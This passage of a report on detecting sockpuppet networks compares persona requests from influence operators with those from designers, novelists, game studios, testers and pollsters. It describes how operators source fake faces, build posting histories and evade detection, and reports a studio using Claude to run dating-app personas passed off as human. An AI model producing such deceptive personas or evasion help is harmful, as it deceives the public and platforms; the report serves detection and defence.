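Many users ask for people who differ from one another, including novelists, who have no use for forty similar characters. A request is better evidence of a sockpuppet network when it goes beyond variety to what an outsider might notice, such as asking that no two bios share a phrase or that the people never seem to know each other. Novelists and game designers usually want characters with ties to each other, because neighbours in a story are more interesting when they are married, in debt or feuding with each other.

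### Profile pictures

For several years, operators got AI-made faces from generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN trains one neural network to make images and another to tell them from real photographs. The website This Person Does Not Exist, which appeared in 2019, used a GAN to show visitors a new face each time they refreshed the page. DFRLab calls it the preferred source of faces for sockpuppets. Visitors couldn't choose a face's age, sex or surroundings, so operators wrote no description that a provider could have read.

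Diffusion models, such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, start with random noise and remove it in steps to produce an image that fits a written prompt. They gave operators control over what their invented people look like, but required operators to describe those people in words. The company behind the model receives that description unless the operator runs the model locally.

STOIC apparently used diffusion models as well as GANs to make portraits. In another operation, which DFRLab thought was probably by the same group, more than 100 accounts had portraits from diffusion models, and slightly different pictures of the same man appeared on several accounts. DFRLab suspected the portraits came from Midjourney, which returns four images at a time. Where it had found fewer than four versions of a man, it reasoned that the rest might belong to undiscovered accounts.

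The wording of a prompt can affect the pictures in recognizable ways. A network on X that promoted the president of the 2023 climate summit in Dubai had portraits of women with matching compositions, Emirati landmarks and mugs. To see how this could happen, DFRLab gave several image models the same sentence about a woman in front of a monument and changed only her nationality. The models tended to place each woman beside a famous landmark from her own country. A provider that received a batch of such prompts could see the template, while a social media company would have to infer it from similarities between the pictures.

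#### Snapshots and character art

An account that poses as a real person for months may need more than one picture of the same face, in settings such as a kitchen, a football match and a parked car. The pictures should be plain enough to look like a friend took them. Some of the 230 Georgian accounts showed pictures of idyllic family life, which JAMnews says made them seem more trustworthy.

A game studio that needs character art might want one face from several angles, in costume and in the game's visual style, but it doesn't need players to mistake a drawing for a photograph. A user who asks for poor lighting and an unremarkable face is trying to make a picture pass as a real snapshot. That request deserves more attention than one for a painted portrait, particularly if the user wants dozens of people pictured the same way.

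A request for pictures of the same person in several settings is still far from proof of a sockpuppet network. Film-makers need family photographs for the walls of a set. DFRLab had Midjourney put one invented person in front of the Statue of Liberty, the Eiffel Tower and three other landmarks to demonstrate what the software could do. Many people also want AI-made pictures of themselves. *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* describes an experiment in which 817 American adults rated AI-generated headshots as higher in quality than professional photographs of the same people. Someone who uploads their own face and asks for six casual settings may just be filling in a dating profile.

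Realistic portraits of ordinary-looking people were also hard to generate. In May 2025 DFRLab found that diffusion portraits often had studio lighting and flawless skin, and that models tended to produce caricatures when told to depart from conventional beauty. Faces from older GANs looked more ordinary because the training photographs came from Flickr. Image models have improved since then, so an operator may now need fewer attempts, giving a provider fewer requests to notice.

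#### Photographs of real people

Some networks still take their pictures from real people. ISFED (2026), an election watchdog in Georgia, investigated 1,551 fake Facebook accounts that had inflated the likes on a pro-government broadcaster's post. On two days in April, one network created ten accounts under different names with photographs from a single Pinterest user. ISFED also found accounts that shared the same profile picture and others with AI-made faces, so the operators evidently used whatever pictures they could easily get.

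Operators can combine the methods. Graphika's *Portrait Mode* describes profile pictures that merged GAN faces with stolen photographs, which took analysts longer to detect than either would have alone. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) reports on at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that gave real influencers AI voices and redrew their lips to match scripts about the trade war between the United States and Canada. The network's 3,201 videos had drawn 22.1 million views since 7 August. AI often wrote the scripts, so a provider might have seen those, but the operators didn't need to request invented faces.

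Image companies can pass on part of what they know by marking the files their models produce. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, summarises tests from March 2026 in which LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled all images and videos from OpenAI's models. Results were less consistent for other companies' models, and Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Even a perfect label would show only that a picture was AI-made, which is also true of the honest user's improved headshot.

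### How common AI-made faces were on Twitter

Two research groups measured the share of AI-made profile pictures on Twitter in 2023. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2024) had the larger sample. Both groups looked for GAN faces, so their figures apply to an earlier generation of fake accounts.

| | Ricker and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
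| Dates of collection | 7–15 March 2023 | 1 June 2023 |
| Sample | 14,989,385 profile pictures | 254,275 active users |
| Method | A trained image classifier, with manual checks to estimate errors | The position of the eyes, with people checking the results |
| Share with AI-made faces | 0.052% | 0.021% to 0.044%, as a lower bound |

Yang and colleagues relied on the fact that GANs put the eyes in the same place in every picture. They estimated that between 53 and 112 accounts in the sample used such pictures, which corresponds to about 10,000 accounts active on Twitter each day.

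Ricker and colleagues trained a classifier on faces from This Person Does Not Exist and on real photographs. Twitter resizes and compresses uploaded pictures, which can hide the traces a detector relies on, so the researchers uploaded their training images to Twitter and downloaded them again. The classifier flagged 7,723 accounts, or about one in 1,900. They estimated that 1.4% of the flagged pictures, or roughly 108, were real, and that the classifier missed about 3% of the faces it was built to find.

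These error rates apply only to faces from StyleGAN2, the software behind the website. The researchers would have missed stolen photographs and portraits from diffusion models. Both groups also drew their samples from a stream of new tweets, so they would have missed any account that only liked other people's posts, as Meliorator's sparse bots did.

In Ruhr University Bochum's *How Common Are Fake Profile Pictures on Twitter?*, Jonas Ricker notes that these faces are harder to trace than stolen photographs, but within nine months X had suspended more than half of the accounts his group found, according to The Decoder. Many of the accounts had appeared in bulk shortly before the researchers collected their data. Large clusters of them posted near-identical messages about giveaways, cryptocurrency and pornography, while others discussed the war in Ukraine, vaccines or elections.

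One operator may have hundreds of accounts, and many of these accounts were probably selling something, so the 0.052% figure is not an estimate of how many people run influence operations.

*Beyond Disinformation*, a review from March 2026, still cites both studies for the prevalence of AI-made faces and mentions another that found fake profile images in more than 60 influence operations in Twitter's dataset. Repeating the measurement would be harder now, because many methods designed for GAN images fail on diffusion images, as *Detecting AI-Generated Images via Diffusion Snap-Back Reconstruction* (2025) explains. *TrueFake* (2025) says that detecting AI-made images on social networks is far from solved, partly because the networks keep changing how they process uploads.

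More recent evidence comes from individual networks. Myth Detector ran the profile photos of its 230 Georgian accounts through Hive Moderation, a commercial detection tool, which rated every photo more than 90% likely to be AI-made. Because the researchers already suspected those accounts, the result doesn't show how many other accounts on the same sites have AI-made faces.

### Posting histories

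An account with no past posts looks new, however good its bio. The largest group in Yang and colleagues' collection had 1,066 accounts, which averaged about 15 tweets and 10 followers each. The rest averaged about 509 tweets and 68 followers. When the researchers checked in December 2023, all of the 1,066 accounts appeared to be suspended, compared with 14.9% of the others. The 1,066 had also been reposting a common set of accounts in a coordinated way, which may have led to their detection, so the difference in suspensions doesn't show that a longer history protects an account.

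Meliorator's operators tried to make their bots blend in. The bots mostly followed accounts with more than 100,000 followers, and they followed genuine accounts that matched the politics and interests in their bios, so the bio determined part of each bot's history. The bots also wrote original posts and reposted other people's, but they generally avoided replying to direct messages, which would have required responding in real time.

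In a request to a language model, a posting history would look like a batch of filler posts about the weather, a dog or last night's match, written in a persona's voice and unconnected to any campaign. Each post is harmless, but a large batch of dull posts helps distinguish a sockpuppet network from other uses. A novelist usually wants posts to advance the plot or reveal character. A software tester may want dull posts, but often doesn't care whether they sound like the same person from one month to the next. Someone who asks for a year of small talk from each of forty people, and checks that details such as a dog's name stay the same, is taking more care than most tests require.

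The dates in such a request can be evidence for or against a sockpuppet network, because only some publishing systems let an author backdate a post, meaning give it an earlier date than the day it went up. An operator who owns a fake news site can put any date on its articles. Other sites stamp every post with the time of upload, so an operator with a new account there can't use a set of posts dated last spring, except perhaps in a faked screenshot. That operator has to post filler for months or get an older account.

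A request for past dates therefore fits a novel or a test database at least as well as it fits a sockpuppet. Future dates fit a sockpuppet operator better, because eight weeks of scheduled small talk would let forty accounts build a posting history in real time. Marketing agencies also schedule posts in advance, but normally for a client's own account, not for forty private citizens.

An operator who buys or reuses an old account gets genuine dates and someone else's posts. *Beyond Disinformation* describes "profile repurposing", which can involve changing an account's profile or screen name. An operator who does this may need only a new name and bio, so a provider that looked only for requests for a whole history would miss them.

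### How alike invented people are

Sockpuppet operators want personas that seem unconnected, but language models tend to give similar answers to the same request. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked each model 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of the model Qwen both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

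*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) argues that those numbers overstate the problem. Jiang and colleagues compared their results with the similarity of answers to unrelated questions, which is very low, although they describe this as a reference for the scale rather than a matched baseline. Two answers to the same question share a topic and a format even if they express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at such pairs and found that 20% to 32% had a similarity above 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two or three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Without comparable answers from people, it's hard to say whether models are more repetitive than a crowd of humans would be.

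Two short bios of residents of the same county will be similar because of their length and subject, even if different people wrote them. An investigator who treated high similarity as proof of a common author would wrongly suspect many real people.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse, so an operator who asks for more variety may get some. Without such a change, answers can be very similar. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. Neither study tested persona profiles, so neither can show how often models reuse a name or a life story. DFRLab's pictures of women with their national landmarks suggest that stereotypes do get into images, but they were a small demonstration rather than a measurement.

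A persona can also be too consistent. In Olejnik's experiment, four models replied as each of eight personas to 180 Reddit threads, first to the original post and then to a comment that had won the argument, which made 11,520 replies. A language model, run separately, scored each reply from 1 to 5 for style, tone and political stance, and the average of the three measured how closely the reply matched the persona. Typical scores were between 4.1 and 4.3. The choice of persona affected the results more than the choice of model did.

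Olejnik also scored how strongly each reply expressed the assigned ideology. For a typical persona, the standard deviation of that score across topics was only about 6% of its average. He proposes that investigators look for this "excessive consistency", because he expects a real person's tone and opinions to vary more between conversations.

The idea is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Olejnik measured only model output, with no human commenters for comparison. The model that graded the replies had also written a quarter of them. Committed partisans can be very consistent too, so a social media company would need to know how often real users are as consistent as the models before using the measure. Schaeffer and colleagues wanted a similar human baseline for the Hivemind.

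Similarities between personas are more useful to a social media company than to a model provider. The provider already knows that its own model wrote the list of people, and the model's habits will show in a novelist's list as much as in a sockpuppet operator's. The provider can also see directly that a persona is consistent if a program sends the same description with every request. A social media company sees accounts that supposedly belong to unrelated people, so a shared phrase or face can be evidence that they don't.

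Even there, similar writing may show only that people used similar tools. Many honest users have a chatbot write their bio, and Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that two people could get nearly the same text even from different companies' models. Technical evidence can better separate honest users from sockpuppets. Meliorator gave all its bots the same user agent string, the label a browser sends to identify itself, and the FBI advised social media companies to review accounts with suspicious strings.

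Operators who run a model locally, where no provider can see them, may not meet refusals either. Olejnik ran his models on ordinary computer hardware, and they refused none of the 11,520 requests. By a standard rule for estimating a rate when the count is zero, the true refusal rate in that setting is probably below about 0.026% (3 in 11,520).

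## People invented for product design, fiction, games and software testing

Product designers, novelists, game studios and software testers also ask for invented people. Their requests differ from a sockpuppet operator's mainly in how many people they want and what they ask for next. The numbers in the table are rough estimates because few people outside research publish their prompts.

| Work | People per project | Whom they resemble | Political views | Usual next request |
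|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product design | One to about five | The product's expected users | Rare | An interview with the persona, or a reaction to a prototype |
| Fiction | A few to a few dozen | People in the story's setting | When the plot needs them | Relationships, scenes and dialogue |
| Games | Dozens to hundreds | Residents of an invented or real place | Common, often as loyalty to a faction | Spoken lines, daily schedules and quests |
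| Software testing | Hundreds to thousands | The app's expected users, or nobody in particular | Rare, unless the software sorts people by politics | A file or program that loads the profiles into the app |

### Design personas

The designers of a budgeting app might invent Denise, a 52-year-old nurse who works nights and keeps missing bills, so they can discuss what she needs instead of what "the user" needs. Her profile would list her goals and frustrations and probably include a portrait, and few people outside the team would see it. *Personagram* (2026) cites research in which designers used personas mainly to communicate and considered them too abstract and impersonal to guide design decisions.

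*Deus Ex Machina and Personas from Large Language Models* (Salminen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) was a large early test of language models for this work. The researchers had the June 2023 version of GPT-4 invent 450 people with addictions to alcohol, opioids, gambling, online shopping or social media. Sending the same prompt repeatedly produced nearly identical people, so they asked for 30 brief profiles at a time and then had the model expand each one. They requested these profiles in JSON, a text format that programs can read.

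A provider would have seen 15 lists of 30 people, all with an addiction, followed by requests to describe each person in more detail. A sockpuppet operator who kept getting the same person would probably use the same method, so neither the two-step method nor the wish for variety is much evidence of a sockpuppet network.

The finished descriptions averaged 382 words, far more than most social media bios can hold, and only eight mentioned the person's physical appearance. Four researchers on the team and five public health professionals generally found the people believable and consistent. The professionals, who rated a sample of 30, thought them slightly more stereotyped than the researchers did. The researchers did not tell the professionals that a computer had written the descriptions, but they did explain what a persona was, so the professionals had no reason to think they were reading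 about real patients.

The prompts didn't name a country, but software that guesses nationality from names put 385 of the 450 people (85.6%) in the United States. Newer models may behave differently. Still, a designer in Finland who doesn't specify a country could get dozens of Americans without meaning to. A provider that compares a user's location with the personas' locations should therefore check whether the user or the model chose the country.

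In *Using AI for User Representation*, Salminen, Amin and Jansen (2025) collected 83 persona prompts from 27 research articles. Prompts from 17 of the articles indicated how many people to invent, and 12 of those asked for one. The largest requests, for 15, 20 and 30 people, came from studies of university bias, personality questionnaires and persona pictures, not from the design of a particular product.

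Political ideology and political party each came up once in the collection, while age came up 16 times. Prompts in only two of the 27 articles asked for pictures. Prompts in 14 asked for structured output such as JSON or a table, and those in 11 limited the length, sometimes to 20 or 30 words. The commercial operator Anthropic described in 2025 also kept personas as structured data, but that format is common in honest work too. Working designers may use it less than these researchers, who often wanted to analyse the results with a program.

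In one project in the collection, researchers asked a model for nearly everything a sockpuppet operator could want. In *An Empathy-Based Sandbox Approach to Bridge the Privacy Gap*, Chen, Ye and Li (2023) let participants try out the lives of invented people, so they could see how personal data affects things like online advertising without exposing their own. The prompts covered a portrait, a personal description, a daily schedule, a browsing history, social media posts, and the device and browser each person used. One prompt told the model to act as "a game event designer", although the project wasn't a game.

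This project's request is a lookalike, meaning that it resembles an influence operation's request but serves another purpose. A reviewer who counted suspicious fields would rate it much more suspicious than the request from STOIC, the Israeli campaign firm, for bios by age, gender and location. The participants used the personas in a sandbox, and nobody had to believe the people were real.

A designer's next request is often more informative than the profile. In *She was useful, but a bit too optimistic* (Deep, Bharadhidasan and Kocaballi, 2025), eight professional designers talked to "Alice", a fictional restaurant owner whom GPT-4 played by voice. They interviewed her, brainstormed with her and asked her opinion of a prototype. The designers liked the quick feedback but worried about bias and excessive optimism, and wanted Alice to supplement real users rather than replace them. *PrivacyMotiv*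 (2025) likewise cites research in which AI-written personas were often more informative and consistent than human-written ones, but risked repeating stereotypes.

Alice spoke only to people who knew she was invented, whereas a sockpuppet operator who has asked for fictional people usually asks next for something they can say to strangers. The two uses are harder to distinguish when a designer asks what Denise would write in an app store review, because the provider can't tell from the review whether anyone will post it.

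### Fictional casts

Writers usually need characters who affect each other. *Constella* (2025) describes a study of 14 writers who struggled to invent characters who could influence existing ones, and to work out the relationships between them. The researchers built a tool that suggests related characters, writes several characters' journals at once and has characters respond to one another. Eleven writers used it for about a week and created larger communities of connected characters.

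A request for such ties or for secrets suggests that the people are meant for fiction. Among the 150 attributes listed in the 83 prompts for user personas, "dark secret" appears once.

The absence of these details is much weaker evidence. A writer who needs names and jobs for forty mourners at a funeral may not care whether they know each other. Political views are also weak evidence, since a novel about a council election needs voters on both sides.

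### Townspeople in games

Game characters can have detailed profiles. *From World-Gen to Quest-Line* (2026) describes a system for role-playing games that generates a world and then fills it with characters from its factions. One of them, Isha Brinehand, leads a dockers' syndicate and holds grudges. She secretly paid for blackouts during labour negotiations and is hiding a deserter under a false name. Her profile also lists a conflict, a rivalry and an ally.

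Isha is political, but her politics belong to an invented city, and an operator needs opinions about parties and disputes that real people recognise. Some game characters, though, live in places that look real. *Breaking the Assistant Mold* (2026) describes PersonaWeaver, which generates whole populations for settings based on films and television shows, including a snowy Minnesota town and a rural Texas town with a high school football stadium. The prompts describe each place without naming the show, so that the model can't just copy the show's characters. A provider that saw only the Texas description would have no obvious clue that it came from a television drama.

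PersonaWeaver also gives its characters moral stances and reactions other than polite compliance, because language models tend to make everyone sound like a helpful assistant. Game designers want disagreeable characters too, so a request for them is not a good sign that someone is planning arguments on social media.

Games can also need as much small talk as a sockpuppet network. *Democratizing Game Modding with GenAI* (2025) gives a prompt for creating a character in Stardew Valley, a farming game, with 15 to 20 lines of dialogue that suit the character's personality and a schedule for each day of the week. At that rate, thirty new townspeople would need 450 to 600 lines. The schedule contains map coordinates for places such as the shop and the saloon, which are useless on social media. It also repeats every week, whereas an operator's posting schedule has to follow the calendar.

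An invented social network inside a game is harder to tell from a real one. If players can scroll through the townspeople's posts on a phone, the studio needs usernames, short bios, profile pictures and posts that sound spontaneous. The studio will probably also specify when each post appears, for example after the player finds the mayor's body, and which posts contain clues. A feed that the studio writes before release can't respond to this week's news.

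A provider may see some characters again when people play the game. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes several systems in which a language model writes dialogue or interprets what players type. If such a game used a provider's model, it might send the same character description with every message. The commercial operator that Anthropic described in 2025 probably did the same, but it attached real social media posts, whereas a game would send the player's words and the state of the quest.

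Other games don't need a provider during play. *Fixed-Persona SLMs with Modular Memory* (2025) describes small models that developers train to play particular characters and that run on a player's own computer. A provider might see the characters during development but none of their dialogue during play.

Players normally know which characters the computer controls. Fortnite's Darth Vader speaks in a recognisable voice, used with permission from the actor's estate, but few players will mistake him for a human player. A multiplayer game that filled empty matches with computer opponents under human-sounding names would come closer to deceiving players.

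### Software test data

A developer testing a social app may need thousands of fictional users to find out whether search still works or pages load fast enough. Having a chatbot write 5,000 profiles is slow, so the developer is more likely to ask for a short program that generates them. The program might use Faker, the free tool that the Russian bot software Meliorator also used. The chatbot's provider would then see the code and perhaps a few sample profiles, but not the full list.

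Testers often want data that tends to break software, such as a surname with an apostrophe, a name too long for its box, an empty bio, or two accounts with the same email address. A sockpuppet operator has little use for such data. Testers can also use email addresses that don't work, while an operator often needs a working address to receive a confirmation code.

Data for a sales demonstration looks more suspicious because it has to appeal to a client, so the salesperson wants natural names, pleasant portraits and posts that sound like people talking. The request may be almost identical to one for forty residents of a county, with some posts added. If the app is for local communities, the developer may choose a real county so that the client recognises the street names.

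Test users can be active on a real social network without deceiving anyone. *WES* (2020) describes WW, a simulation in which Facebook ran bots as test users on its own infrastructure. The bots could send each other friend requests and messages using the same underlying code as real accounts, but privacy constraints kept them apart from Facebook's real users. A provider that helped write such bots would see software for fake accounts that befriend and message one another. To judge whether the accounts were deceptive, it would need to know whether the public could see them.

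### A novel about a troll farm

Suppose a novelist is writing about a troll farm, an organisation that pays people to run fake accounts. The novelist asks for a dozen convincing accounts, with bios, opinions chosen by the troll farm's boss and posts that must not look coordinated. The request lacks most of the features that usually point to fiction. The invented people have no relationships with each other, they all push one political line, and the novelist says outright that the accounts are meant to deceive, because in the story they are.

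A novelist writing about a sockpuppet network also has to show who types the posts, what they think of the job and perhaps how someone catches them. The writer might ask for a mistake that a sharp reader could spot, such as two accounts using the same odd phrase, while a real operator would want help removing it.

The amount of text requested is another clue. A novel can print perhaps a few dozen fake posts before readers get bored, so writing one is unlikely to explain a request for a year of posts from each account. A game about running a troll farm could use thousands, because players may want new posts each time they play.

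Games can also need made-up attacks on fictional characters. *High-quality generation of dynamic game content via small language models* (2026) describes DefameLM, a small model that writes such attacks. Its input includes a sender and a target, each with a faction, personality traits and separate public and private catchphrases. In one example, a pessimistic knight attacks an obnoxious noblewoman. A sockpuppet operator's instructions for attacking a politician could have much the same structure.

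The names in a request are better evidence than its structure. A sockpuppet operator could use attacks on a real candidate in next month's election, but has little use for attacks on a fictional noblewoman. Some novels and games do include real politicians, so a real name doesn't rule out fiction. It is much harder to explain why someone writing a novel would paste in this morning's comments from a local Facebook group and ask for replies, since characters in a novel don't need to answer real people.

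An invented setting doesn't prove that a request is innocent. A sockpuppet operator could ask for posts about a fictional candidate and change the name afterwards. That would work for general complaints about taxes or corruption, but less well for posts that depend on local details. A provider that sees only the fictional version may be unable to tell the operator from a novelist.

### A demonstration network that opens to the public

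Suppose a start-up building a social network for neighbours asks for 200 people with portraits, bios and a month of posts, so that the app looks busy in demonstrations. The profiles are test data as long as only the staff can see them. Showing them to investors as samples doesn't deceive anyone either, but telling investors that the 200 are members would be a lie about the business.

The profiles become sockpuppets when the start-up opens the app to the public and presents them as members. A woman who joins to find a plumber sees 200 neighbours and can't tell that the company controls them all. The founders may not have planned this when they made the request, and they can decide on it later without changing the names, bios or pictures or asking the model for anything more. A provider that flagged the start-up as an influence operation would be wrong about its purpose, though the app would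 have fake accounts after the launch.

Reddit's founders did something similar by hand. According to VentureBeat, Steve Huffman said the team submitted a huge amount of content under fake accounts to make the new site look popular. In Big Think's *Faking (Then Making) It*, his co-founder Alexis Ohanian says many of the early users were the two of them using aliases. They worried that newcomers would be discouraged if one person seemed to have submitted every link. Ohanian doesn't feel too bad about it, because the site had no comments at the time and he couldn't praise his own posts.

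The aliases were still sockpuppets, since the founders wanted visitors to think each one was a different person. But the founders needed only what Ohanian calls "silly user names", so a start-up that fills a site this way may never request fictional people in bulk.

Dating sites have a stronger reason to invent detailed members. In 2014 the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, settled a case against JDI Dating, an English company that ran 18 dating websites (FTC, 2014). According to the agency, people with free accounts received romantic messages that seemed to come from members nearby, but had to pay to reply. It said almost all of the messages came from computer-generated profiles that the company called "Virtual Cupids". In a post for businesses, the FTC gave the example of HeidiHi from Arlington Heights, who loved sporting events and spending time with her family, details that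 would also suit a profile made for software testing.

JDI labelled the profiles with a small "v" inside a "C", but users were unlikely to notice the icon or understand it. The settlement required the company to pay $616,165 and to tell potential members clearly that they would receive messages from virtual profiles that were not real people. A start-up that keeps its demonstration profiles after launch can avoid the same deception by using labels that new users will understand.

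An AI provider may have trouble detecting a deception even when its model writes everything the invented members say. Anthropic found that a Chinese studio had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and write messages for the invented members. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people, although the studio advertised the service as fully human. The deception was visible in the design of the apps, which mixed about three AI personas with every real person in the same feed and gave users no way to tell them apart. Anthropic says it wasn't visible within any exchange, and the studio's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary roleplay or companion app.

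## Synthetic survey respondents and simulated publics

Survey researchers' requests resemble a sockpuppet operator's more closely than those of designers, novelists or testers do. Survey researchers need many fictional people at once, with demographics that match a real population's, and with home towns and usually political views. They then tell a language model to answer questions as each person would. A model instructed this way is a synthetic respondent, and researchers often call a group of them a silicon sample.

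The request for forty residents of one county would suit this work well. A pollster might want a rough idea of how the county feels about a new data center before paying for a real survey. Design personas rarely include politics, but this pollster would probably include it from the start. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes extensive use of silicon samples in psychology, economics, sociology and marketing, so providers probably see many requests of this kind.

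### From census tables to answers

To build a synthetic sample, a pollster starts with population statistics. The simplest tables cover one attribute at a time, such as the share of residents over 65 or the share with a degree. Drawing each attribute separately can produce implausible people. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who earns $500,000 a year but can't afford health insurance. They started instead from Census Bureau data on how age, sex, race and state occur together, and drew 1,000 people for each state.

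The pollster then writes up each combination of attributes, either as a bare list or as a short first-person backstory in which the speaker might say that he is conservative, white, male and a strong Republican. Some pollsters also have a model add a job, hobbies and habits. The model answers the survey question once for each person, and the pollster adds up the answers. Finally, the pollster compares the totals with real people's answers, since otherwise nobody can tell whether the sample is any good.

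If B stands for a backstory and V for a vote in favour of the data center, the estimate is:

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

P(B) is the share of the population that fits the backstory, and P(V | B) is the model's estimate of how likely such a person is to vote in favour. Suppose 60% of the county's voters live in its main town. If the model estimates that 40% of town voters and 70% of rural voters would vote in favour, the overall estimate is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 52%. Models learn from internet text, which represents some groups much better than others, so the pollster takes the population shares from a census or survey and uses the model only for the answers.

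A careful pollster gives the model descriptions of a county's residents, with attributes in exact proportions, instead of asking the model to supply them. The provider can see this in the requests. A sockpuppet operator's accounts only need to look like a cross-section, so exact proportions are mild evidence of survey research.

### The first silicon samples

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced silicon sampling using GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. For each participant in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, they wrote a backstory from up to ten of the participant's answers, including race, age, party, church attendance and interest in politics. GPT-3 then completed a sentence about how the person had voted that year.

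The simulated vote matched the real participant's 85% of the time for 2012, 87% for 2016 and 89% for 2020, even though GPT-3's training data ended in 2019. The backstories included the person's party, which makes these figures less impressive. The match rate was 97% for strong partisans in all three years, but only 53% for independents in 2020, which is close to chance.

Argyle and colleagues also had GPT-3 list four words that a given person might use to describe supporters of each party. They mixed these lists with lists by real people and showed them to 2,873 evaluators, who judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be written by humans. Using GPT-3 for this study cost $29. Four words are much easier to fake than months of posts, but the researchers warned that such models could help someone target groups with misinformation or fraud.

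An operator could use a silicon sample to estimate which of five slogans appeals most to rural retirees, then write the posts by hand. Survey questions make it less likely that the invented people will become sockpuppets, but they don't rule out an influence operation.

### Real details and invented ones

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tried to simulate particular people. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also took the General Social Survey, a standard questionnaire on social and political attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers from different amounts of information, but was never given the answer it had to predict.

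| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, given for everyone | 59.3% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Using demographics was barely better than giving everyone the same answer. Using the paragraph people wrote about themselves, the closest thing in the study to a social media bio, was no better than using demographics. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which simulates how Canadians with different skills might judge their country's AI strategy, cites a figure of 85% for agents built from the same 1,052 interviews. That figure is the simulation's accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency. Calculated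 the same way, the best result in the table would be about 92%.

The simulated people were also too partisan. When Claude had only demographics, the average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.57, compared with 0.26 among real participants. Adding interviews and survey answers reduced it to 0.38. In five psychology experiments, simulations based only on demographics exaggerated effects by a median factor of about eight, and those given the most information by about five.

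The most detailed prompts, from Park and colleagues, would look alarming to a reviewer because each contained thousands of words of a real person's life story and an instruction to imitate that person. The People's Mojahedin operation also had Claude imitate a real man based on his own words, but its purpose was to converse with his contacts, whereas Park and colleagues asked for survey answers and choices in experiments.

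Real details made simulations more accurate, but invented ones can make them less accurate. Li and colleagues compared four types of persona. The simplest contained only attributes drawn from the census. The second added details such as income and occupation, which a model chose from fixed categories. The third added politics and leisure in the model's own words, and for the fourth, the model wrote a free description. Six open-weight models produced about a million personas in total.

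The researchers then had models vote as these people in past presidential elections. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and cast the votes, the bare census personas came closest to the real results. The more the model had invented, the further left the simulated vote shifted, until the Democrats won every state in 2024. The embellished personas also tended to prefer environmentally friendly cars, liberal arts degrees and *La La Land* over *Transformers*, but the researchers had no human answers to compare these with. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026) reports a similar problem. Using personas with measurable attributes such as income, GPT-4.1 got only five of nine states right for 2024, and its mistakes favoured the Democrats.

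A pollster who knows this research has a reason not to ask a model for colourful life stories. A sockpuppet operator doesn't need a representative electorate and may want those stories. A request for forty residents with colourful life stories is therefore more suspicious than a request for forty bare combinations of age, sex and job, but only slightly. Li and colleagues chose their persona types from common practice, so plenty of honest researchers evidently let models embellish.

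### One respondent at a time, or all at once

Researchers don't agree on how to question a synthetic sample. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) distinguishes slow sampling, where each prompt produces one or a few responses, from fast sampling, where one elaborate prompt produces a large set. To a provider, fast sampling can look like a bulk persona request. Slow sampling looks more like the commercial operation that Anthropic described in 2025, where a program kept sending persona descriptions back to Claude. Neither pattern is unique to influence operations, since survey researchers use both methods.

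The slow method can get the split between answers wrong. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives an example with two possible answers, A and B. A model chose A in all 200 attempts when asked for one response at a time, but correctly put the split at 70% to 30% when asked to describe how a group would answer. A pollster who only wants percentages may get more accurate ones by asking for them directly than by generating fictional respondents.

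Some of this work may also move off providers' systems. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tests a small model that runs on a laptop. The paper defines error as the share of answers that would have to move to a different option to match the real survey. On opinion surveys of types the small model had trained on, its error was 6.1%, compared with 6.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 6.1% for Opus 5.5. On new questions, the small model's error was 4.7%, compared with 3.7% for Opus 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. The small model may be good enough for a pollster with a familiar topic, and no provider would see the requests.

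### Ready-made people

Anyone who needs invented people can also download them. *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes Persona Hub, a collection that the Chinese company Tencent derived automatically from web data. Its purpose was to add variety to AI training data, since a model will write a different maths problem for a nurse than for a carpenter. *Polypersona* (2025), a project on synthetic survey responses, started with 200,000 personas from Persona Hub and narrowed them to several thousand.

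The chip company NVIDIA offers collections of fictional people that match real countries. *Nemotron-Personas* lists ten, including the United States, Japan, India, Brazil and France. The American collection has a million people, but NVIDIA advertises it as six million personas because it describes each person in six ways, for instance as a worker, a traveller and a cook. According to *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025), anyone may use the data for research or business.

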